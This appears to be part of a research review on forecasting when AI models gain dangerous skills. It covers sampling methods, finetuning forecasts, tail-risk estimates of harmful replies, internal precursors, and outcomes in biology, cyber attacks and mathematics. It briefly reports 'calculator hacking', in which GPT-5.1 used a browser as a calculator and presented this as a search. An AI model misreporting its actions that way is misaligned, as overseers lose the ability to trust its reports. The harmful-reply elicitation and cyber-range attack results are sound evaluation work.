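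Learning an easier solution first can further delay a skill. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, small networks first predicted each symbol from how often it had appeared, and only later switched rapidly to predicting it from the symbol before it. The experiments gave evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the skills that worry safety teams. Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition early in the training of two open language models, Pythia and OLMo, but this does not show that complex skills form the same way in those models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that a model trained on Shakespeare shifted suddenly from fragments to coherent words, with no corresponding change in its loss curve. The model has only 3.6 million parameters, so the result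 is mainly a reason to track other measures besides loss.

### Chance between training runs

All these explanations treat a model of a given size, trained in a given way, as either having a skill or not. But training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they do not see how much the outcome depends on chance.

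Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers, varying only the random starting point and data order. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that handled the longer sums well and a group that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high. The average score and the share of successful networks rose much more gradually.

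The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not cause the split. The possibility of success did appear abruptly, since no network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer sums, and some with three layers did. But networks had to be well above this minimum size before most of them succeeded.

A hypothetical example shows how an average can hide sudden jumps. Suppose five sizes of model have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and a model scores 90% with the skill and 0% without it. The average scores for the five sizes are 9%, 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%, which rise in a straight line, though no single model gets any of those scores. A developer who trains one model at each of the three smallest sizes has a 32% chance of seeing three zeros. The next model would then have a 70% chance of scoring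 90%, and if it did, the developer would think the skill had appeared suddenly.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a small public language model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions in the mixture, nearly all versions of the smaller model scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all did about as well as guessing or better. The larger of the two models needed less exam data to become reliable.

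The versions that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. Part of the jump therefore came from learning how to answer, so a sudden rise in a test score does not necessarily mean that a model has gained knowledge. The versions' losses on the training text did not split into two groups, so a developer could not have used those losses to tell which versions had the skill.

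This is good evidence that chance matters for small models, but rebuilding two layers differs from training a large model from scratch. If large models behave similarly, a forecast should give the probability that a model of a certain size will have the skill, rather than the size at which the skill appears. A developer also could not assume that a model is safe because an earlier one with the same recipe and size showed no dangerous capabilities in testing.

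### Methods that no earlier model used

Some skills appear because developers start doing something new. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete even four steps of the running-total task in a single turn. R1, the version trained to reason first, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. A trend fitted only to models that answer at once would not have shown this increase.

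Tools can also make skills appear suddenly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a shift in emphasis from what a model learns in training to what it can learn during use. The harness that gives a model its tools is ordinary software, so someone can improve it after the developer has finished testing the model. The model can then gain a new skill without any change in loss or training compute.

Erdil argued in March 2025 that forecasters should start from the difficulty of the task, instead of past performance, when predicting skills that current AI lacks. People who extrapolate from past trends have tended to assume that future AI will be a better version of the AI they know. In 2013, for example, Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over and expected computers to do best where programmers could specify a problem precisely. Deep learning then produced systems that do many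 tasks without anyone understanding their internal calculations.

Erdil takes the human brain as proof that a task is possible and estimates what an AI system would need to match it. The system would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run, about 10²⁴ operations to train (that rate for a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years), as much data as a person learns from, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack such an algorithm.

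Erdil uses thermodynamics to derive a limit of 10⁴⁵ operations on evolution's search for such an algorithm, and evolution used far fewer. Researchers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by 2025. Erdil assumes that the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what researchers had used and the limit, and that their total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a probability of about 20%. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives the 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 mentioned earlier.

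The argument's weakest step is assuming that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which reflects ignorance more than evidence. It is more convincing about the order in which skills will arrive. Evolution has had much longer to refine movement and perception than scientific reasoning. Erdil therefore expected AI to match people at science sooner than at physical tasks, although an influential study had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models. Later results support Erdil. OpenAI's models have produced groundbreaking mathematics, while METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

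If the same reasoning holds for biological weapons, AI will be able to work out why an experiment failed before it can physically carry out experiments. Developers could use this order to decide which tests to write first, even if no current model passes them, but not to predict the year the tests will be needed.

### Which jumps a forecaster could have foreseen

A jump can have several of these causes, so each row of the table describes what a forecaster could do if that cause were the only one.

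| Explanation | Smooth underlying quantity | Could a forecaster have seen the jump coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring of a task with many steps | Success rate on each step | Yes, after identifying the steps and measuring success on sequences of several lengths |
| Loss threshold | Loss, but not the skill itself | Only if an earlier model with the same recipe had already crossed the threshold |
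| Induction heads | None known before the change | Not the first time, but later models changed after a similar amount of training text |
| Grokking and similar plateaus | Growth of the mechanism inside the network | Only with a way to measure the mechanism, which researchers have usually built after seeing it finished |
| Chance between training runs | Probability that a run learns the skill | As a probability, after many runs at each of several smaller sizes |
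| New training method or tool | None in earlier models | Not from the trend; the difficulty of the task may show that the skill is feasible, but not when it will arrive |

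## Finding signs of a skill before tests can register it

A score of zero does not prove a model lacks a skill. The model may succeed too rarely for a small test to catch, or training may have built only part of the mechanism the skill needs. Several research groups have tried to detect these early signs and use them to make forecasts.

### The detection floor

Every test has a detection floor, a success rate below which it will probably record no successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

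To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n failures, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

The formula assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. Models tend to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, so even 100 attempts at each of ten tasks reveal little about how a model would do on any other task.

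Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model trained to refuse them. The model's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

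Large developers face the same problem. Before a release, OpenAI replays old user conversations with the new model and counts unwanted behaviour in its replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the lowest rate this method can measure as one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

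### Sampling until something succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured lower success rates by sampling more answers to harder questions. Their procedure, PassUntil, requires a series of small models trained in the same way and a task whose answers a program can check. The tester samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is 1 or 2, and records the number of samples, K. The estimated success rate is r / K. Sampling stops at 100,000 answers per question, so PassUntil can measure rates down to about one in 100,000.

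The tester then fits a curve to the rates of the small models:

−ln(success rate) = c × N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. This is the direct formula for accuracy from the discussion of test scores, with model size in place of compute. Hu and colleagues derive it from the scaling law for loss. The probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the losses on those tokens. If every one of those losses shrinks towards zero as the same power of model size, their sum does too.

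Suppose a model with 10 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 100 million succeeds once in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has fallen by 20%, from 11.5 to 9.2. If it falls by another 20% with each tenfold increase in size, a model with 1 billion parameters will succeed 0.06% of the time and one with 10 billion will succeed 0.28% of the time. All four models would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions with one attempt at each.

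Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. The table gives the predictions they made by fitting a separate curve to each question. For the hardest questions, which the models answered correctly too rarely to fit a curve, they used the loss on the correct answer as a guide.

| Task | Predicted score | Actual score |
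|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, first series of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Programming problems, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.31% | 0.26% |

These forecasts of very low scores are accurate, but they extrapolate only a short way. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train.

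The formula did worse on eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On three of them, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 samples. On the other five, success rates accelerated relative to the formula, so a forecast based on small models would have been too low.

Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of reasoning steps cannot cause this acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task and growth slows. They suggest that networks can contain more than one mechanism for the same task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. The invented example can be extended with a second mechanism, for which the negative logarithm of the success rate starts at 40 and falls by 60% with each tenfold increase in size. This mechanism makes no visible difference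 in the two smallest models, but the model with 10 billion parameters succeeds 7.7% of the time, 28 times as often as forecast. Hu and colleagues found that a curve with two mechanisms fitted their data better, though they call their test superficial.

Small models also have to be well tuned before their results form a usable curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could not recover the law by trying only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. It became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. A forecaster who trains each small model once, with default settings, may therefore mistake poor tuning for the absence of a trend.

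### Finetuning smaller models on the task

Finetuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than ordinary prompting does, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They use the size of this shift to predict when the skill will appear without finetuning.

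The method requires several versions of a model saved during pretraining, all of which still fail the task, and a set of training examples. It has three steps:

1. Finetune every saved version on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples, and test the results.
2. For each amount of data D, estimate E, the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise. Scores follow a flat line that bends upward at E.
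3. Fit E = k × (ln D)^α + C, and extend this curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

The result is an estimate, with a range of uncertainty, of the loss at which a model should start to pass the test from a prompt alone. A scaling law then converts that loss into the compute or model size needed to reach it.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, and the forecasts for all four tests did. They then removed the strongest of the small models from the fit to find out how early the forecast would have worked.

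| Test | Further compute that the forecast spanned |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

A lead of four times the compute is useful to a developer that raises compute gradually, but a single new model generation could increase compute by more than that. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, though smaller models could already solve some of the test problems.

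The standard of 0.1 is also fairly loose, because a difference in loss of about that size can separate models several times apart in scale. Another forecast by Snell and colleagues shows this. They finetuned Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them without finetuning. The fit put the point of emergence at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues could not check this forecast.

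Nobody knows why finetuning shifts the point of emergence. It might speed up a change inside the network, or bring out a skill that is already there. Snell and colleagues caution that the method may work less well in settings such as agents, where a model might have to combine many skills. To use it for a weapons skill, a developer would also need hundreds of worked examples, and that collection would itself be dangerous.

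### Forecasting the worst case over many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts what an existing model will do when far more people use it. A company may test 1,000 queries before release and then receive billions, so it needs to estimate the risk from queries much worse than any it has tried.

Their method starts with a sample of queries and a definition of the harmful behaviour. For each query, the tester measures the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one reply shows the behaviour, and converts it to a score:

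ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the share of queries that exceed it:

ln(share above ψ) = a × ψ + b.

In a set of n queries, the worst should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back to a probability. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries exceed higher scores.

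The formula implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. After two more tenfold increases, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability of 1.7%.

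Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. In most tests they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes far less computation than sampling replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. That average somewhat exaggerates the practical problem, because an error between two negligible probabilities counts as much as one between 1% and 50%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all scores.

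They also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling replies and looking for a key piece of harmful information anywhere in the text. The forecast of the worst query's probability was off by an average of 17 percentage points.

Low probabilities can add up to a high risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.005% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, using the fitted tail to account for queries rarer than any in the test.

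The main weakness is that the tested queries have to resemble the later ones, and attackers change their approach when a model refuses. With ten data points, the fit is also sensitive to which queries were sampled. The method gives no information about a larger model, because the model stays the same and only the number of queries grows.

More recent methods measure rare outcomes with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by how much less probable it is under the original model. If the altered model gives such replies 10% of the time and each is 1,000 times less probable under the original, the original rate is 0.01%. They can estimate rates of this size from 500 samples, while 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful reply. The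 method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on small open models.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how rare extreme behaviour is using only a model's replies. For example, they find the prompts that produce the most extreme 10% of replies, search variations on those prompts for more extreme replies, and multiply the shares from each stage. Three stages of 10% give 0.1%. They applied this to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but the behaviour they tested was writing excessively long replies. The search requires a way to rank failures by how close they are to success, which many dangerous tasks lack.

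### Watching for an earlier change inside the network

Research on grokking has shown that a skill can develop inside a network while test scores stay flat. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used one such internal change as a warning sign for induction, the skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. The sign was the formation of the previous-token head, the first of the two attention heads that induction needs.

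Howe trained 30 small transformers (the standard design for language models) with identical settings but different random starting points. The alarm went off when the previous-token head's score passed a fixed level. Howe counted the skill as present when the model became much better at predicting repeated text.

The alarms went off in almost exactly the same order as the runs gained the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training. An alarm based on training loss had the same correlation but a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Correlation alone is therefore a poor way to judge an early-warning signal.

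The task was easier than the correlation suggests, because all 30 runs gained the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A guess of step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps. The internal signal allowed a much narrower forecast. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the true time in all 15 of the others.

Howe also trained models that could never gain the skill, to count false alarms. In ten runs the training text contained no repetition, so the network could not learn induction, and the alarm never went off. Howe then designed an artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful even without induction. In ten runs on this language, again without repetition, the previous-token head formed and the alarm went off every time.

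Requiring a second signal, a slight improvement on repeated text at the same moment, eliminated these false alarms. In ten runs that could learn induction in this language, the combined signal gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. A forecaster therefore has to know what other purposes a precursor might serve, which is much harder to determine for a large model trained on ordinary text.

A fixed delay of 975 steps also did not hold for every training recipe. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the skill 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the training steps needed for the skill to appear, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the skill would appear at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. A range based on this ratio contained the actual step in all five runs at a new learning rate.

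Applying this to a commercial model would require a known precursor for the dangerous skill, and researchers have found precursors for very few skills. Developers also usually train one large model at a time, so they have no set of similar runs for measuring the ratio or the false alarm rate.

### Today's model with extra effort

A simpler way to look ahead is to give a current model far more attempts, tools or thinking time than a normal test allows. For example, a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a model succeeds only with these extra resources, a later model may succeed with far fewer.

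The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much more models can do with more thinking time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier found a doubling time of 4.7 months with the lower limit, so tests with the higher limit showed what tests with the lower one would show about 13 months later, if the trend held.

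Testing with the lower token limit also understated the pace of progress. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

The benefit of more inference compute depends on the task and on how testers use the compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. They raised the token limits, let models summarise their earlier work to save space, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. Resubmitting helped on every benchmark where they tried it. Splitting the compute among separate attempts helped most on question answering and least on tasks where a model changes files or programs as it works.

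Telling the model whether each submission was correct made a large difference on some benchmarks. A hacker often gets this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while a novice in a biology laboratory may wait days for an ambiguous result. Extra effort is therefore likely to preview cyber skills better than laboratory skills. AISI likewise finds the largest gains where models can check their own work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

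An average success rate is not enough to predict what more attempts will achieve. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, the average is also 1%, but extra attempts add nothing. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore models each problem's success rate, using at most about 100 samples per problem to predict results for up to 1,000 attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also accounts for the token limit, since some attempts fail only because they run out of tokens. AISI still lists predicting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones as an open question.

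More effort also stops helping when a model is stuck. In tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, the cost of each success first fell as the budget grew and then rose, as they had expected. They attribute the rise to runs that continue after a fatal mistake or on a problem the model cannot solve at any budget. A success may also be useless to an attacker if only one attempt in 100 is right and nobody can tell which.

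The preview fails completely when the next model gains its skill from a new training method. For example, sampling more of DeepSeek-V3's short answers to the running-total task would probably not have shown how well R1 would do after being trained to reason before answering. If a model fails a task even after testers try hard to draw out the skill, the result is therefore reassuring about that model but much less so about the next one.

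### What the forecaster has to know beforehand

All these methods start from a skill or behaviour that someone has already named, but they need different materials, and their developers have tried them on very different models.

| Method | What the forecaster must have | Largest models tried |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling until a success | A task with automatic checking and a series of small models | 2.4 billion parameters |
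| Finetuning | Training examples of the task | 13 billion parameters for checked forecasts, 70 billion for the unchecked one |
| Fitting the tail | Representative queries and a definition of the harmful reply | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Internal precursor | A known precursor and runs that cannot gain the skill | Two-layer networks for the forecasts |
| Extra effort | Tasks on which testers can recognise success | Frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview |

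Only the first two methods forecast when a larger model will gain a skill, and they have been checked only on models far below the frontier. The methods that testers have used on leading models predict what an existing model would do with more users or a bigger budget. Extra effort is the most practical of the five methods for the next frontier model, since developers can use it now without special training runs.

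OpenAI's method of replaying conversations partly avoids the need to name a behaviour beforehand, because an automated audit also searches the new model's replies for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. OpenAI applied the audit to past releases and found that it would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Predicting how often a known behaviour will occur is still difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They think most of the error probably came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The audit needs an existing model, so it can give warning before a release but not before a training run.

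## Judging when a measured skill becomes a danger

The methods described so far forecast what a model can do in a test. Whether the skill causes harm depends on what else a harmful project needs, and on whether AI is a better way to do the work than the alternatives. Outcomes can therefore stay flat for years while a skill improves steadily, then change within months.

### Why outcomes can jump when skill does not

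As in the 50-step tasks discussed earlier, an attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. When some stages are much harder than others, the hardest one largely determines the result. In the invented example below, a small group wants to make and release a biological weapon. One AI system perfects the group's planning and search for materials, while another helps only with the laboratory work.

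| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory | Release | Average of the stages | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 80% | 1% | 50% | 55% | 0.36% |
| Help with planning and materials | 100% | 100% | 1% | 50% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Help with laboratory work | 90% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 7.2% |

The first system would score higher on a test that averaged the four stages, even though an attack with the second is 14 times as likely to succeed. The example also shows how risk can jump suddenly. AI could improve at planning for years with almost no effect on the risk, until a modest gain in laboratory help multiplied it by 20.

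The same model applies to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) notes that a failure in any part of the research process can constrain the entire loop. It predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If AI made 80% of a researcher's work instantaneous, the researcher would be only five times as fast.

Outcomes can also jump when AI becomes cheaper than the alternative. If an attempt costs c, checking its result costs v, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average cost of one success is

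(c + v) / p.

People have a reason to switch to AI once its average cost per success falls below h, the cost of getting the work done another way. Suppose each attempt costs $100, checking it costs $300, and hiring a specialist costs $5,000. The break-even success rate is then 8%. A success costs about $5,700 at a 7% success rate and about $4,400 at 9%, so a gain of two percentage points could make AI less expensive than the specialist. In practice, the switch is more gradual because people face different prices and take time to notice the change.

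The cost of checking results often matters more than the price of the AI. If a program could check each result for free, the break-even rate in this example would drop from 8% to 2%. AI should therefore break even earlier in programming, hacking and mathematics than in laboratory biology, where results are slow to check.

In March 2026, Cotra suggested another possible source of a jump. People can rarely split a one-hour programming task among several workers, but they routinely split a year-long project into pieces that each take a few weeks. If AI agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, teams of them might keep making progress on software projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

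"Consistently" is a demanding condition. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, an 80-hour horizon at 80% reliability requires a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach that range between August and October 2027. The trend would not look unusual at that point, even if the effect on software projects were large.

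### Biology: high scores and a disappointing laboratory trial

By mid-2025, AI scores on biology tests were already alarming. OpenAI's o3 had scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Two experiments then examined whether novices could use such knowledge.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Some novices had AI models and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

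The laboratory results were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. Their tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those who had only the internet.

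With so few successes, the true effect could be from about ten percentage points worse to seven points better. Even the top of that range is below the gain of at least ten points required by the sample threshold for "substantially helps a novice", which suggests that mid-2025 models would have missed the threshold on this workflow.

The individual tasks gave some hint of a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Across all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. We would expect these results if AI helped with some stages and left the hardest ones about as hard as before, but chance could also have produced them.

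A forecaster who treated the virology score as a direct measure of danger would have set the date for crossing the danger threshold too early. But the trial doesn't show how long the gap between score and danger will last. GPT-6 Astra came out about a year after the trial ended, and newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment or at guiding someone who does not know what to ask. A determined group could also work for longer, practise the hard steps and recruit someone with experience.

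### Cyber security: was Mythos Preview on the line?

AISI raised its estimate of how fast AI hacking ability was improving even before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete at roughly eight months, and a later estimate put it at 4.7 months. A forecaster working before Mythos could therefore have predicted that task length would grow by a factor of either 2.8 or 5.9 over a year, depending on which estimate they used.

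To measure how models handle longer attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested models on a 32-step range. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026, a gain of about 0.45 steps a month.

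AISI allowed more tokens when it evaluated Mythos Preview in April. With the larger limit, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Even if progress had been twice as fast with the larger limit as with the smaller one, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 would have averaged only about 18. Mythos Preview was therefore above the earlier trend, although the comparison relies on one range and few attempts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring among the largest AISI has seen on its ranges.

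Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. This was a sharper change than the rise in the average number of steps completed, from 16 to 22, because a model that gets only halfway through the attack steals nothing.

The average number of steps completed would not have predicted very well how often models finished the attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish 22% of its runs, and one averaging 22 steps would finish 46%. Both figures are higher than AISI observed, probably because some steps were much harder than the rest and stopped most runs. Success on those few steps would be a better basis for forecasting when a model will finish the attack than the average number completed.

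It was still uncertain whether such skills would work against better defences. AISI's newer ranges include real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one of these ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 completed it in two of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, but the results show that both can sometimes get past these defences. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

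Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the more dangerous of the two even if their skills are equal. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published its weights (its parameters) in November, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. It refused none of AISI's tasks anyway. In the earlier risk model, publishing the weights raises the number of groups that can try without changing each attempt's chance of success, and no capability score would measure that difference in danger.

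This second date is easier to forecast than the first. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the estimate implied an open equivalent between October and January. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell within that range. A developer who sees a dangerous skill in a new closed model can therefore give defenders a rough deadline, even if nobody predicted the skill.

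### Mathematics: the sharpest jump on record

Mathematics is a harmless case with unusually good records of outcomes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is 16 times the previous record pace of four in a year. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved on November 20 while working with internal Claude models.

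Extending the yearly count would have given a forecaster no warning of this, but test scores would have given some. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Contest problems have known solutions, however, and according to a comment thread on the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved only three of the 50 unsolved problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection by August 2026. A reasonable forecaster could have expected more solutions soon and still underestimated the scale of what followed.

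In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

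At a success rate of 1%, a solution would have cost $10,000 to $100,000, with the top of that range comparable to a researcher's annual pay. At 6%, even the highest cost is well below a year's pay. Checking is also unusually cheap in mathematics. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, had fully certified 42% of OpenAI's results. With attempts this cheap, a company can work through thousands of famous problems in one batch, which no group of mathematicians could do.

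djbinder found no support for the idea that AI had solved only problems that a single clever counterexample could settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

The main weakness in any forecast was the missing record of failures. When OpenAI announced its first ten results around the start of August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from another OpenAI announcement before the October release. The price was also unclear. OpenAI's wording, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, suggests about $2,000 for all ten solutions, but Willison understood it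 as the cost of each. This tenfold difference in price changes the break-even success rate by the same factor.

Counts of solved problems also depend on when somebody updates the list. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but people had only just rediscovered or verified the solutions. Such late updates can inflate a count by a few problems but could hardly account for a sixteenfold rise among problems that specialists follow closely.

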